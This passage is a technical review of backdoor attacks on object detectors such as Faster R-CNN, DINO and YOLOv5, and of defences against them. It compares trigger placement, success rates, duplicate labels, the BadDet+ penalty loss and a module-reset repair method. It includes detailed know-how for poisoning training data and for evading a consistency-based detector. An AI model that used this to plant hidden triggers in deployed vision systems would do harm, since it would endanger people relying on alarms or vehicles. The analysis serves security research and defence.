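The attacks worked about as well with "sheep" as the target class as with "person", even though "person" is the most common class in VOC 2007 and "sheep" is much rarer. An attacker does not need many real sheep in the dataset, because each poisoned image adds false ones. Global success was 61.5% with "person" and 69.4% with "sheep", but this does not prove that "sheep" is an easier target. The success rate leaves out objects that already belong to the target class, so it counts people only when the target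 is "sheep".

For the random-position test, Chan and colleagues varied the trigger's position in both the training and test images. In the regional attack, the trigger could be anywhere inside the object's box, and the success rate did not fall. Dunnett and colleagues found a similar result on traffic signs, where the regional attack on Faster R-CNN succeeded on 95.7% of marked signs with fixed trigger positions and 94.0% with random ones.

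A backdoor trained with the trigger in only one position may work much less often when the trigger is elsewhere. Liu and colleagues ran the global attack on DETR, a transformer detector without a proposal stage, and always placed the trigger in the top-left corner during training. They then tested it at 144 positions in a grid across the image. The average success rate was about 4%, whatever the size of the trigger. Within an area of 80 by 80 pixels around the corner, it was 13% for a trigger 10 pixels wide and 51% for one 50 pixels wide. A trigger that was 50 pixels wide in training succeeded in 87% of cases at that size, and less often when it was enlarged or shrunk. DETR is a different kind of detector, but these results suggest that attackers have to vary the trigger in training if they want to vary it later.

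### Small objects

The regional attack succeeded on 88.2% of objects in VOC 2007 but 62.8% in COCO. Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to COCO's many small objects, which the backdoored detector fails to detect even with a trigger on them. The design of Faster R-CNN makes this explanation plausible at both stages.

The smallest anchors that Ren and colleagues used for COCO measure 64 by 64 pixels. A 40 by 40 pixel object centered in such an anchor has an IoU with it of only 1,600 / 4,096 ≈ 0.39. An anchor normally needs an IoU above 0.7 to be labeled "object", so the small object is matched only through the rule that gives every object its best-matching anchor. It therefore contributes fewer training examples to the RPN than a large car, which may match dozens of anchors, and the RPN's proposals for it tend to be worse.

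Even if a proposal reaches the head, RoI pooling has to fill its 7-by-7 grid from only a few values, because the object covers about two and a half positions of the feature map in each direction. These values have to represent both the trigger and the object. A 29-by-29-pixel chessboard covers 93% of a 30-by-30-pixel object, so the head receives little information about the outline it needs to place the box.

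The illustration with three classes shows what happens when the trigger reaches the head only weakly. Suppose that the change in the logits is proportional to the strength of the trigger's signal, where 1 is the full signal:

| Strength of the trigger's signal | "Car" | "Person" | "Background" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 11% | 83% | 5% |
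| 1 | 2% | 96% | 2% |

(Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.) The switch from one label to the other is fairly abrupt. At half strength, "car" and "person" have equal confidence, and neither reaches the 0.5 that Chan and colleagues require. The attack has failed by their definition, although the detector no longer recognises the car confidently.

Tests by Dunnett and colleagues support the explanation by size. On COCO, they measured a success rate of 99.5% for the same regional attack on Faster R-CNN, compared with 62.8% in the original paper. They scaled the trigger to 10% of the object's shorter side and left out objects whose shorter side was less than 40 pixels, for which the trigger would have been smaller than 4 pixels. They also used a newer version of Faster R-CNN and placed a blue square in the middle of the object, so size may not account for the whole difference.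 The lower rate is closer to the chance of success on any object in a photograph, including those that are hard to detect, while the higher one applies to objects large enough to carry a usable trigger.

### Distant triggers

The global attack was weaker than the regional one on both datasets, even though its chessboard was larger. Chan and colleagues point out that the trigger in the corner of the image and the object it should affect may be in different places. One can estimate how far apart they can be for a Faster R-CNN with VGG-16.

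The head classifies a proposal using only the feature-map positions inside it. Each position depends on a patch 196 pixels across, which is 32 less than the 228 for an RPN score because the RPN's three-by-three window adds one position, or 16 pixels, on each side. A trigger more than about 100 pixels outside the proposal therefore cannot affect the features that the head uses to choose a class. In a street photograph 1,000 pixels wide, a chessboard in the top-left corner cannot directly change the label of a pedestrian on the right, however many poisoned images the attacker supplies. VOC photographs are small and their objects often fill much of the frame, which may be why a trigger in the corner still reached 61.5% there.

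The results for YOLOv3, the one-stage detector in the same study, are consistent with this explanation. On VOC 2007, the regional and global attacks both had a success rate of 75.7% against YOLOv3, while against Faster R-CNN the global attack's rate was almost 27 points lower than the regional attack's. YOLOv3 has a much deeper backbone, in which each position can draw on a larger part of the image. On COCO, however, the global attack was also less successful against YOLOv3, at 48.5% compared with 59.4% for the regional attack.

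Distance is probably not the only cause. A trigger at a random position is on average closer to the objects than one in the corner, so random placement should have helped the global attack on Faster R-CNN, but success fell slightly, from 61.5% to 58.9%. Perhaps a trigger whose position varies is harder to learn, and this cancelled out the benefit of the shorter distance.

Objects beyond the trigger's reach also affect training. In a poisoned image, a distant car is labeled "person", but its features contain no sign of the chessboard, so the head is trained on an ordinary car with a wrong label. If 30% of such cars are mislabeled, the head minimizes its loss by lowering its confidence in "car" to about 70%, which is still enough to report the car correctly. This may partly explain why the mAP on clean images was 0.8 points lower after the global attack than after the regional one on both datasets,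 although a difference that small could also be chance.

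## Does the trigger replace the correct label or only add a false one?

The success rates reported so far measure how often a false label appears on a marked object, but not how often the correct label disappears. In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues measured both and found that a Faster R-CNN trained on poisoned data often reports a marked object twice, once under the target class and once under its correct class. On traffic signs, the detector still reported the correct label in most cases.

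### Counting the correct labels that survive

Dunnett and colleagues introduced the true detection rate (TDR), the share of objects marked with the trigger that the detector still reports under their correct class. They used an IoU threshold of 0.5 for both TDR and their attack success rate (ASR). An attacker who wants to replace the correct label needs a high ASR and a low TDR. The researchers marked one object at a time, so a photograph with five suitable objects gave five test images, and the trigger on one object could not affect the result for another.

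The table shows their results, in percentages, for Chan and colleagues' regional attack. "Fixed" is an average over three trigger layouts (high on the sign, low on the sign, or both), each with its own detector.

| | COCO, ASR | COCO, TDR | Mapillary fixed, ASR | Mapillary fixed, TDR | Mapillary random, ASR | Mapillary random, TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 99.5 | 44.7 | 95.7 | 85.7 | 94.0 | 97.9 |
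| FCOS | 99.5 | 75.9 | 93.3 | 34.5 | 84.9 | 67.0 |
| DINO | 99.3 | 58.3 | 94.1 | 5.8 | 83.4 | 14.4 |
| YOLOv5 | not tested | not tested | 96.6 | 3.1 | 93.3 | 7.6 |

When the two rates add up to more than 100%, the excess is the smallest possible share of objects that received both labels. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, this is 99.5 + 44.7 − 100 ≈ 44%. On Mapillary, at least 81% of the signs received both labels with fixed trigger positions, and at least 92% did with random ones.

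Whether such an attack counts as a success depends on how success is defined. *Phantom* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to overlapping objects, generally counts an attack as successful only if the target label is present and the original label is gone. By that standard, the attack with random positions succeeded on at most 2.1% of marked signs, although its ASR was 94%. But for misclassification attacks, the formula in *Phantom* requires only that the false label be present.

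More than one attack produces duplicates. Dunnett and colleagues also tested Morph, which Doan and colleagues had designed for real traffic signs. On Faster R-CNN with fixed positions, Morph had an ASR of 70.6% and a TDR of 84.5%, so at least 55% of marked signs received both labels.

The 2022 results already contained signs of this. Chan and colleagues scored their detectors on attacked images against the true annotations. Average precision is computed class by class, so a false "person" box on a car does not lower the score for "car". That score falls when correct "car" boxes are lost or when their confidence drops below that of false ones.

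In the global attack on VOC 2007, many objects must have kept their correct label and gained a false "person" label. Faster R-CNN's mAP against the true annotations was 57.3%, compared with 66.4% on clean images, even though 61.5% of the objects received a "person" label. A class's average precision cannot exceed the share of its objects that the detector finds, so if all the relabelled objects had lost their correct label, the mAP could hardly have been much above 40%. The comparison is rough because mAP weights classes equally, whereas the 61.5% figure weights objects equally.

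In the regional attack on COCO, by contrast, the mAP against the true annotations fell from 36.1% to 5.3%, which means few usable correct labels can have remained. This is hard to reconcile with the TDR of 44.7% that Dunnett and colleagues measured for the same attack on the same dataset, though differences between the two groups' set-ups may explain the discrepancy.

### How one object gets two labels

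The RPN usually sends the head several proposals for the same object. With PyTorch's default settings, the first round of NMS deletes a proposal only if its IoU with a higher-scoring one is above 0.7, so boxes that overlap a little less all go on to the head.

In Debian's copy of PyTorch's *roi_heads.py*, which contains the second stage, the training code adds the annotated boxes to the RPN's proposals, so perfectly placed examples are always available. In operation there are no annotated boxes, so the head classifies only the RPN's proposals.

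After the softmax, the code turns every class score except background into a separate detection with its own box. The final NMS compares only boxes of the same class, so the correct and false labels can both remain in the output, as in the earlier stop sign example. Detectron2 and MMCV, two other common computer vision libraries, also run NMS class by class. MMCV does this by shifting the boxes of each class by a different amount, so that boxes of different classes cannot overlap.

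Two proposals for the same object can disagree when only one contains the trigger. Suppose a car's box measures 200 by 100 pixels and has a 10-by-10-pixel trigger in its top-left corner. One proposal fits the car exactly. Another has the same size but lies 40 pixels further right, so it leaves out the trigger. Its IoU with the car is 16,000 / 24,000 ≈ 0.67, which is low enough for both proposals to survive the first round of NMS and high enough for both to count as the car. Some of the trigger's signal may still reach the second proposal, because each position on the feature map depends on a large patch of the image, but the signal will usually be weaker.

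In the earlier example of a car and a chessboard, which used invented figures, the full signal gave 96% for "person" and a quarter of the signal gave 81% for "car". If one of the two proposals received the full signal and the other received a quarter of it, the detector would report both labels with high confidence.

A proposal is less likely to miss a trigger in the middle of the object. A proposal with an IoU of at least 0.5 must cover at least half of the object's area. The covered part is a rectangle inside the object's box, so it must be at least half as wide and half as high as the box, which means it reaches the centre. Dunnett and colleagues placed the trigger in the centre on COCO but not on the Mapillary signs, which may be one reason Faster R-CNN kept more correct labels on the signs. All four detectors also kept more correct labels when the trigger's position was random than when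 it was fixed.

Position cannot explain everything, though, because FCOS and DINO mostly kept fewer correct labels on the signs than on COCO. The datasets differ in other ways too. For example, the Mapillary training set was small. Dunnett and colleagues describe 50 images as about 2% of it, which implies roughly 2,500 images in total.

MMCV can optionally run NMS across all classes together, which would remove most duplicates. This would not necessarily help the defender. The false labels usually have high confidence, so NMS would often delete the correct label and keep the false one.

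### The unstated confidence threshold

Dunnett and colleagues do not state how confident a detection had to be to count towards ASR or TDR. That threshold affects whether the two labels in a duplicate can come from the same proposal. One softmax cannot give two classes more than 50% each, so with a threshold of 0.5 the labels must come from different proposals. With PyTorch's default of 0.05, a single proposal can produce both.

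The lower threshold, 0.05, seems more likely. Dunnett and colleagues used the default PyTorch training pipeline, and their clean Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO, 37.0, matches the figure PyTorch lists for its standard weights. A TDR of 97.9% is also easier to reach if weak detections count. This evidence doesn't prove that the threshold was 0.05, but if it was, some of the surviving labels may have been too weak to matter in practice, and a system that ignores scores below 0.5 would keep fewer duplicates than the table suggests.

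The same regional attack on Faster R-CNN and COCO had a success rate of 62.8% in 2022 and 99.5% in 2026. The later test left out small objects, which probably explains much of the gap, but the threshold may also explain part of it. The earlier example of a half-strength trigger, with 45% each for "car" and "person", failed only because Chan and colleagues required a confidence above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.05, it would count as a successful attack and also as a surviving correct label, so borderline objects like this one would raise both ASR and TDR.

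The two groups also poisoned their training images differently. Chan and colleagues marked and relabelled every object outside the target class in a poisoned image, while Dunnett and colleagues marked only one. If every image contained seven suitable objects and 30% of images were poisoned, the first method would mark 30% of those objects and the second about 4%.

This changes how much the head can reduce its loss by learning the trigger. In the earlier calculation, a head that ignored the trigger had an average loss of 0.61 when 30% of cars were poisoned. At 4%, the loss is about 0.18, so learning the trigger reduces it by less. The false label still appeared in the 2026 test, but the smaller reduction may have left the correct label on more proposals. This difference could help explain why so few correct labels seem to have remained in the 2022 COCO test.

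### Does the matching rule explain the duplicates?

Dunnett and colleagues attribute the differences between detectors partly to how training matches predictions to objects. In Faster R-CNN and FCOS, many predictions match the same object. The loss from a marked object is spread over all of them, so any single prediction that still gives the correct class is penalized less. In DINO and YOLOv5, they argue, each object matches exactly one prediction, which receives the full penalty.

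This description is right for DINO but not for YOLOv5. The YOLOv5 training code assigns an object to every anchor whose shape is similar enough, both in the grid cell that contains the object's centre and in neighbouring cells. One object therefore usually trains several predictions, and YOLOv5 needs NMS to remove the duplicates. Yet YOLOv5 kept the fewest correct labels of the four detectors on the Mapillary signs.

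DINO's results on COCO do not fit the explanation either. DINO matches one prediction to each object, yet its TDR was 58.3%, higher than Faster R-CNN's 44.7%. One-to-one matching is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient to suppress the correct label.

Their other explanation, the loss function, fits YOLOv5 better. YOLOv5 scores each class separately with binary cross-entropy. If a marked car has the label "person", the loss for its "car" score p is −log(1 − p). FCOS and DINO use focal loss, which multiplies this term by a factor, usually p², that shrinks when the prediction is nearly right. For p = 0.2, the plain loss is 0.22 and the focal loss is about 0.009, ignoring a constant weight. Training with focal loss therefore does little to lower a "car" score of 0.2, which can be high enough to count as a detection.

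But the loss function cannot explain the result for Faster R-CNN, which uses softmax cross-entropy and still had the highest TDR on the signs. Faster R-CNN generates many proposals per object, and these contain different amounts of the trigger, which may matter more than the loss. Dunnett and colleagues compare complete detectors that differ in backbone, matching and loss. Changing only the matching rule, or only the loss, in a single detector would separate the causes.

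### A penalty on the correct label

To remove the duplicates, Dunnett and colleagues combine relabelling with the penalty mentioned earlier, which applies to high scores for a marked object's correct class. They call this attack BadDet+. For a detector with a softmax, such as Faster R-CNN, the penalty for one box is

−log(1 − σ(s − τ))

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) and τ is a threshold that the attacker chooses. The score s compares the logit z of the correct class with those of all the others, including background:

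s = z(correct) − log(sum of e^z over all other classes)

The attacker sums the penalties for all boxes whose IoU with a marked object exceeds a set threshold, multiplies the total by a weight λ and adds the result to the detector's normal loss. Unmarked objects add no penalty.

With τ = 0, the formula becomes simpler. σ(s) is then exactly the softmax probability of the correct class, so the penalty on a marked car is −log(1 − p(car)). The earlier illustration had these logits for a car before and after training on the trigger:

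| | "Car" | "Person" | "Background" | s | p(car) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still recognised as a car | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2.69 | 94% | 2.75 |
| Misclassified as a person | 1 | 5 | 1 | −4.02 | 2% | 0.02 |

The slope of the penalty with respect to s is σ(s − τ), which here equals p(car). It is therefore large (0.94) while the head still classifies the object as a car and almost zero (0.02) once it no longer does. The penalty rises gradually and, for high scores, grows in proportion to s, although Dunnett and colleagues call the formula a log-barrier and compare it to a wall.

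This penalty may seem unnecessary, because a sampled proposal labelled "person" already incurs the ordinary loss −log p(person). That loss is never smaller than the penalty, −log(1 − p(car)), because p(person) cannot exceed 1 − p(car). For the recognised car in the table, the ordinary loss is 4.07 and the penalty is 2.75.

The penalty probably gives marked objects more weight. PyTorch samples up to 512 proposals per image to train the head, and at least three quarters of them are normally background. The ordinary classification loss is an average over this sample, so it changes little if the head still classifies a few proposals of a marked car as a car. Dunnett and colleagues write the penalty as a sum over all the overlapping boxes, so the background does not dilute it.

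The results for BadDet+ in the same tests were, in per cent:

| | COCO, ASR | COCO, TDR | Mapillary fixed, ASR | Mapillary fixed, TDR | Mapillary random, ASR | Mapillary random, TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 99.5 | 3.2 | 97.8 | 4.1 | 97.0 | 9.1 |
| FCOS | 99.3 | 2.8 | 96.4 | 6.8 | 93.1 | 17.0 |
| DINO | 97.3 | 1.5 | 95.7 | 2.0 | 90.4 | 5.4 |
| YOLOv5 | not tested | not tested | 92.0 | 7.5 | 87.0 | 14.0 |

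On Faster R-CNN, the false label appeared about as often as before, but it nearly always replaced the correct one. The boxes were also accurate, since both rates for BadDet+ stayed roughly constant when Dunnett and colleagues raised the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. In their tests on photographs of real signs, the correct label remained more often than in these digital tests, but much less often than with relabelling alone.

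The stronger attack, BadDet+, also reduced accuracy less on clean images. On the Mapillary signs, it lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN by less than two points, to 54.0 with fixed positions and 53.5 with random ones, while relabelling alone lowered it by about seven or eight points. A customer who tests only on clean images would therefore be less likely to notice BadDet+. The penalty may not be the only reason for the smaller drop, because BadDet+ starts from a detector already trained on clean data.

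YOLOv5 was the exception. BadDet+ had a lower ASR and a higher TDR on this detector than relabelling alone, so an attacker would do better without the penalty. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that YOLOv5's ordinary loss already suppresses the correct class strongly, so the penalty only duplicates this effect and pushes the scores to extremes.

### More poisoned images instead of a penalty

In the main comparison, BadDet+ used a poisoning rate of 50% and the relabelling attack kept its original default, so the comparison was not quite even. Dunnett and colleagues therefore varied the rate for both attacks on the Mapillary signs. In general, a higher rate raised ASR and lowered TDR, and TDR fell faster with BadDet+'s penalty.

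The effect of relabelling alone depended on the detector. On DINO and YOLOv5, it suppressed most duplicate detections once the poisoning rate exceeded 50%. On Faster R-CNN and FCOS, duplicates remained even at 100%. At low rates, YOLOv5 did better with relabelling than with BadDet+, but its mAP fell further.

Even at 100%, each poisoned image contained only one marked object, so the sweep did not test the original recipe of Chan and colleagues.

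The sweep supports Dunnett and colleagues' earlier argument against relying on altered data alone, at least for replacing labels in Faster R-CNN with one marked object per image. But altered data alone were enough to make the false label appear, with an ASR of at least 94% in all three Faster R-CNN tests.

The attacker has to control training to use the penalty. The penalty is used only in training, so it leaves no extra code in the finished model. It also adds little training time. On COCO, each pass through the data took 0.16 minutes longer for Faster R-CNN and 12 minutes longer for YOLOv5, the slowest case. The attacker has to choose the weight λ with some care for Faster R-CNN, because its results varied more with λ than those of FCOS and DINO.

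### What two labels mean for an alarm or a vehicle

The effect of a duplicate depends on what the attacker wants and how the system uses the detector's output. For example, suppose an alarm sounds whenever the detector reports a person with confidence above 0.5, and an intruder carries a trigger that makes the detector report a dog. If the detector also outputs a "person" box with a score of 0.6, the alarm still sounds and the attack fails, even though it counts as a success in the ASR. The TDR therefore matters more than the ASR to this attacker.

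An attacker who wants to cause a false alarm has an easier task. A trigger on a real dog only has to add a "person" box, because the remaining "dog" box does not stop the alarm. Chan and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which a car brakes suddenly because its detector reports objects on a motorway as people. If the car brakes for any person in its path, it will brake even when the detector also labels the objects correctly. For attacks like these, relabelled training data can be enough, without control over training.

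Chan and colleagues also mention a security system that mistakes a hostile car for a person with permission to enter. If the trigger only added the false "person" label and left the correct "car" label in place, the attack would still open a gate that admits any authorised person, but not one that stays shut whenever it detects an unknown vehicle.

A program that counts road users could count the same car twice, once as a car and once as a person. Raising the confidence threshold could make things worse if the correct label has the lower score, because the system would discard it and keep the false one. Other systems may keep only the highest-scoring label for each object. The outcome then depends on whether the correct or the false label scores higher, which neither ASR nor TDR measures.

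The published rates are also for single images, but cameras usually capture an object in many frames. With BadDet+ on COCO, the correct label survived for 3.2% of marked objects. If it survived at that rate in each frame independently, an alarm that needs only one "person" detection in 30 frames would sound in 1 − 0.968³⁰ ≈ 62% of cases. Successive frames are very similar, however, so a detector that misses the correct label in one will probably miss it in the next, and the real figure could be much lower.

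## Which of the two stages carries the backdoor?

If the backdoor sat in only one part of a detector, a defender could replace that part and keep the rest. Replacing it would be easy, because the toolbox described in *MMDetection* (2019) treats the backbone, the RPN and the detection head as separate components that users can reassemble. Finding out which component to replace is harder. An attacker who relabels objects gives false labels only to the head, but Gu and colleagues found neurons that responded to their sticker in the feature map that both stages share.

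Zhang and Liang (2024), in *Towards Robust Object Detection*, proposed a way to find and repair the affected module. They argue that a backdoor usually sits in one module and makes that module's output conflict with the output of the others. In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues called their method the only repair method designed for backdoored detectors, but did not test it.

### Measuring disagreement between the stages

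In Zhang and Liang's example, an attacker implants the backdoor in the head of a Faster R-CNN. The RPN still gives the marked object a high objectness score, but the head misclassifies the proposal. A clean detector should show less of this mismatch between the two stages.

Their test compares the two stages on every proposal. If r is the RPN's score for a proposal and p is the head's, the inconsistency score is

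s = |r − p|

The test discards differences up to a small threshold ε, because the stages' outputs always differ slightly, and averages the rest. If the average is above 0.58, it flags the detector as backdoored. For example, with ε = 0.1 and differences of 0.91, 0.40 and 0.03, the test discards 0.03 and gets an average of about 0.66, so it flags the detector.

The RPN gives one score per proposal, but the head gives several, and the formula does not specify which of them to use. Zhang and Liang do not explain how they compare the RPN's score with the head's, and the choice matters a lot. The table below tries two options for p, using the invented car from earlier sections with an objectness of 0.95 in every row. One option is the probability of the correct class. The other is 1 minus the probability of background, which is the head's estimate that the proposal contains an object.

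| | Head's output: car, person, background | s with the correct class | s with 1 − background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked car | 93.6%, 1.7%, 4.7% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Marked car, misclassified as a person | 2%, 96%, 2% | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Marked car, missed | 2%, 2%, 96% | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The score rises in both attacks when it is computed with the correct class, but this requires annotated images. Using 1 − background avoids the need for annotations, but the score then hardly changes under misclassification, because the RPN and the head both still detect an object and the head only assigns it the wrong class.

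Zhang and Liang's example is a misclassified proposal, but all their experiments use disappearance attacks. Their results may therefore not apply to the attack in their example.

### The scores of four detectors

Zhang and Liang used COCO and a poisoning rate of 5%. The trigger was a white patch in the middle of the object, one tenth the width and height of the object's box. To make marked objects disappear, they shrank the annotated box to zero width and height.

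They tested four two-stage detectors. Besides the standard Faster R-CNN, these were a version with a feature pyramid network (FPN), which provides feature maps at several resolutions, Mask R-CNN, which also outlines each object, and Double-Head R-CNN, which has separate branches for the class and the box. They trained clean and backdoored versions of each from five random starting points. The average inconsistency scores were:

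| | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Faster R-CNN with FPN | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The threshold of 0.58 separates the two columns perfectly, but it lies halfway between the highest clean score (0.55) and the lowest poisoned one (0.61). Zhang and Liang do not report testing it on other detectors. They also do not report how much the five runs varied, so it is unclear whether a gap of 0.06 is large.

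Clean scores are high because, even in an ordinary detector, the RPN passes on hundreds of proposals and the head correctly rejects most of them as background. In a busy image, these high scores could hide a single marked object. For example, if the test keeps 300 ordinary scores with an average of 0.55 and a marked pedestrian adds ten scores of 0.91, the average rises only to 0.56 and the detector passes.

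A more serious problem is that the algorithm takes triggered images as input, while elsewhere in the paper the defender has only a small set of clean images and does not know whether the detector has a backdoor. A defender with triggered images would hardly need the score, because they could check whether the marked objects vanish. On clean images, both stages of a backdoored detector should work more or less normally, and the argument gives no reason to expect extra disagreement between them.

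The comparison also lacks a control in which a clean detector processes the triggered images. A white patch on an object might lower the head's confidence a little even in a detector with no backdoor. The patch covers only 1% of the box, so this effect is probably small, but the margin above the threshold is small too. Wang and colleagues also got uneven results when they tried the test on attacks that affect a whole scene.

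### Resetting one module

To repair the detector, the defender picks the module with the highest average inconsistency and replaces its weights with random values. The defender leaves the other modules unchanged, then fine-tunes the whole detector on clean images. Zhang and Liang also vary the colours of these images and flip some of them.

Resetting the head is less drastic than resetting the backbone. According to *Relation Networks for Object Detection* (2017), the head is usually a shallow network that starts from random weights, whereas the backbone has already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. A reset therefore returns the head to where its training began, but it would also erase what the backbone learned from ImageNet.

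The defender cannot tell from the inconsistency score which module to reset, because the difference between r and p is the same whether the RPN or the head is wrong. If a proposal has an objectness of 0.95 and the head gives it a 4% chance of containing an object, the head may have missed a person, or the RPN may have proposed a patch of wall. The defender needs outside information, such as an annotation, to determine which module is wrong. Zhang and Liang do not say how they resolved this, or which module they reset in each detector.

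The next table gives their results as AP (mAP by the COCO average, on a scale from 0 to 1). "Triggered" images have the white patch on their objects.

| | Images | Backdoored | Plain fine-tuning | Reset and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | triggered | 0.088 | 0.149 | 0.285 |
| | clean | 0.337 | 0.281 | 0.285 |
| Faster R-CNN with FPN | triggered | 0.095 | 0.149 | 0.291 |
| | clean | 0.367 | 0.308 | 0.291 |
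| Mask R-CNN | triggered | 0.098 | 0.164 | 0.301 |
| | clean | 0.373 | 0.313 | 0.301 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | triggered | 0.105 | 0.171 | 0.318 |
| | clean | 0.384 | 0.323 | 0.318 |

At face value, the reset works much better than fine-tuning alone. On triggered images, Faster R-CNN recovers from 0.088 to 0.285 with the reset and only to 0.149 without it.

The paper's abstract calls this a 90% improvement in the "backdoor removal rate". The figure seems to be the relative gain in AP over plain fine-tuning, which ranges from 84% to 95% across the four detectors. It does not mean that the reset removed 90% of backdoors or restored 90% of the missing objects. The paper reports no attack success rate before or after the repair.

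According to the abstract, the repair also reduces accuracy on clean data by less than 4%. That is true only relative to plain fine-tuning, which had already caused most of the loss. Compared with the backdoored detectors, the repaired ones lost between 5.2 and 7.6 percentage points of clean AP, or 15% to 21% of their original score. This larger loss is the relevant one for a customer deciding whether to repair a detector.

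In the table, each repaired detector has exactly the same AP on triggered and clean images. The paper also breaks the results down by IoU threshold and object size, which gives 24 pairs of figures, and all 24 match to three decimals. Zhang and Liang take this as a sign of a complete repair, but the patch should change at least a few detections even in a detector that never had a backdoor. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) added one trigger to each COCO image, and the mAP of a clean Faster R-CNN fell from 37.4 to 33.2. Their trigger was larger than many of the white patches would be, so the loss here could be smaller, but a difference of zero in all 24 cases is not credible.

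The table most likely contains one set of results twice. If these are the clean results, the paper has no valid measurement of how well the repair works on triggered images, and if they are the triggered results, the loss of clean accuracy is unknown. The paper has at least one other error, since a separate test of the data augmentation repeats the results for Faster R-CNN with FPN but gives an AP of 0.297 at an IoU threshold of 0.75, where the main table has 0.317. These figures come from the preprint. A conference version, with Chengyang Li as a third author, appeared at ICPR in December 2024.

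Even correct AP figures would measure disappearance only indirectly. Dunnett and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on COCO with the same trick of shrinking boxes to zero size. Only 44% of marked objects vanished, while the mAP on clean images fell from 37.0 to 20.4. Detectors trained this way often produced duplicate detections and phantom boxes near the marked objects, which lower AP without hiding anything. The low AP of Zhang and Liang's backdoored detectors may therefore partly reflect these extra boxes, and the recovery may partly reflect their removal.

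Zhang and Liang conclude that the attack is concentrated in the module they reset, but they do not report resetting the other module, which would have been the most useful additional control. If resetting the RPN and resetting the head worked equally well, the success of either would be weak evidence of where the backdoor was.

A successful head reset would not rule out the backbone either, because it would show only that the attack needed the old head. Suppose the backbone recognises the white patch and the old head has learned to turn that signal into "background". A new head trained on clean images would not learn that second step, so the attack would fail even though the backbone still responded to the patch.

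### Backdoors in the backbone and the RPN

The Swedish experiment by Gu and colleagues approximates a head reset for a misclassification attack, because they retrained only the fully connected layers, from scratch. The trigger then did much less damage, though still more than in a detector built from a clean model. Most of the effect disappeared with the old layers, but some evidently came from the backbone. This fits the idea that the backbone recognises the trigger and the head attaches the false label.

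In disappearance attacks, the RPN may also carry the backdoor, because deleting a box from the annotations changes the RPN's labels too. In *Label, Verify, Correct* (2021), a paper on teaching detectors new classes from a few examples, an RPN trained without annotations for some classes learned to treat those objects as background and rarely proposed them. Retraining only the RPN's own two layers on a few examples restored many of the proposals, so those layers were responsible for much of the problem.

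Poisoned data contain a weaker version of this signal, because unmarked people keep their boxes and still train the RPN to propose people. Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, tried to hide people wearing a particular T-shirt by leaving them out of the annotations. This worked on one-stage detectors, but they found the signal was usually too weak against Faster R-CNN, where the success rate was below 5% in most of their test videos.

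They blame the way the RPN samples its training examples. Suppose an image has 10,000 background anchors, 40 of which lie on the person in the T-shirt. A random draw of 256 anchors includes, on average, only about one of the 40. If the person had a box, those anchors could count as objects, and the sampler would probably use all of them. Deleting the box therefore mostly removes the person from the RPN's training and does little to teach it that the person is background.

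The head may learn even less. Girshick's original sampling rule leaves out proposals that overlap no annotated box, so the head never trains on an unannotated person standing alone. PyTorch's defaults, however, include such a person as background. The same poisoned data could plant a backdoor in the head of one version of Faster R-CNN but not another.

Ma and colleagues then changed the training itself, in two ways:

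- For each poisoned image, they made a copy with a plain block of colour over the marked person. An extra loss pushed the backbone to produce the same features for both images.
- They gave the marked person a correct box but switched the RPN's labels for the anchors that matched it from "object" to "background".

The average success rate rose to 94%, while the mAP on clean images stayed at 79.8%. Both changes act before the head, and the paper describes no change to the head's labels. This is the best evidence that a backdoor in a two-stage detector need not be in the head. But Ma and colleagues report only the combined result, so the separate effects of the backbone and the RPN can't be determined.

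Such an attack would also undermine the inconsistency test. If a person in the T-shirt produces the same features as a plain block of colour, both stages detect nothing and their scores agree. An attacker who controls training could aim for this agreement.

*Detector Collapse* describes another attack that trains the first stage directly. For two-stage detectors, its loss trains the RPN to raise or lower its objectness scores when the trigger is present. Raising them floods the output with false boxes, and lowering them hides every object. Removing parts of the loss one at a time showed that the objectness part mattered most. But this comparison used YOLOv5, which has no RPN, so it does not show how much the RPN contributes to the attack in Faster R-CNN.

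Which stage carries the backdoor probably depends on the attack. A relabelling attack gives the RPN no false labels and most likely relies on the backbone and the head together. In a disappearance attack, the attacker can choose where in the detector to put the backdoor, at least if they control training.

### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would be to swap modules between a clean detector and a backdoored one. Tong, Li and colleagues do something similar with language models in *Cut the Deadwood Out*, replacing selected modules of a backdoored model with those of another model to remove the backdoor without retraining. Nobody appears to have published such a swap for a two-stage detector.

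The two detectors would have to share a starting point. A head trained with one backbone may be unable to use the features of another, so a hybrid of two unrelated detectors might fail. The experimenter could start with one clean detector and continue training two copies on the same images in the same order, adding the trigger and the false annotations for only one copy. Choosing each of the backbone, RPN and head from either copy then gives eight combinations. Each hybrid should first reach a normal mAP on clean images, because a broken detector also misses marked objects.

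The success of the attack in the hybrids would then show where the backdoor is:

| Modules from the backdoored copy | If the backdoor is in the head | If it is in the backbone | If it is in the RPN | If backbone and head share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Backbone only | fails | works | fails | fails |
| RPN only | fails | fails | works | fails |
| Backbone and head | works | works | fails | works |

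Real results would be less clear-cut because a backdoor can sit partly in each module, so the experiment would need several training runs and should report both ASR and TDR. It should also cover attacks that relabel boxes, delete boxes or change the loss, because each pushes different modules to learn the trigger.

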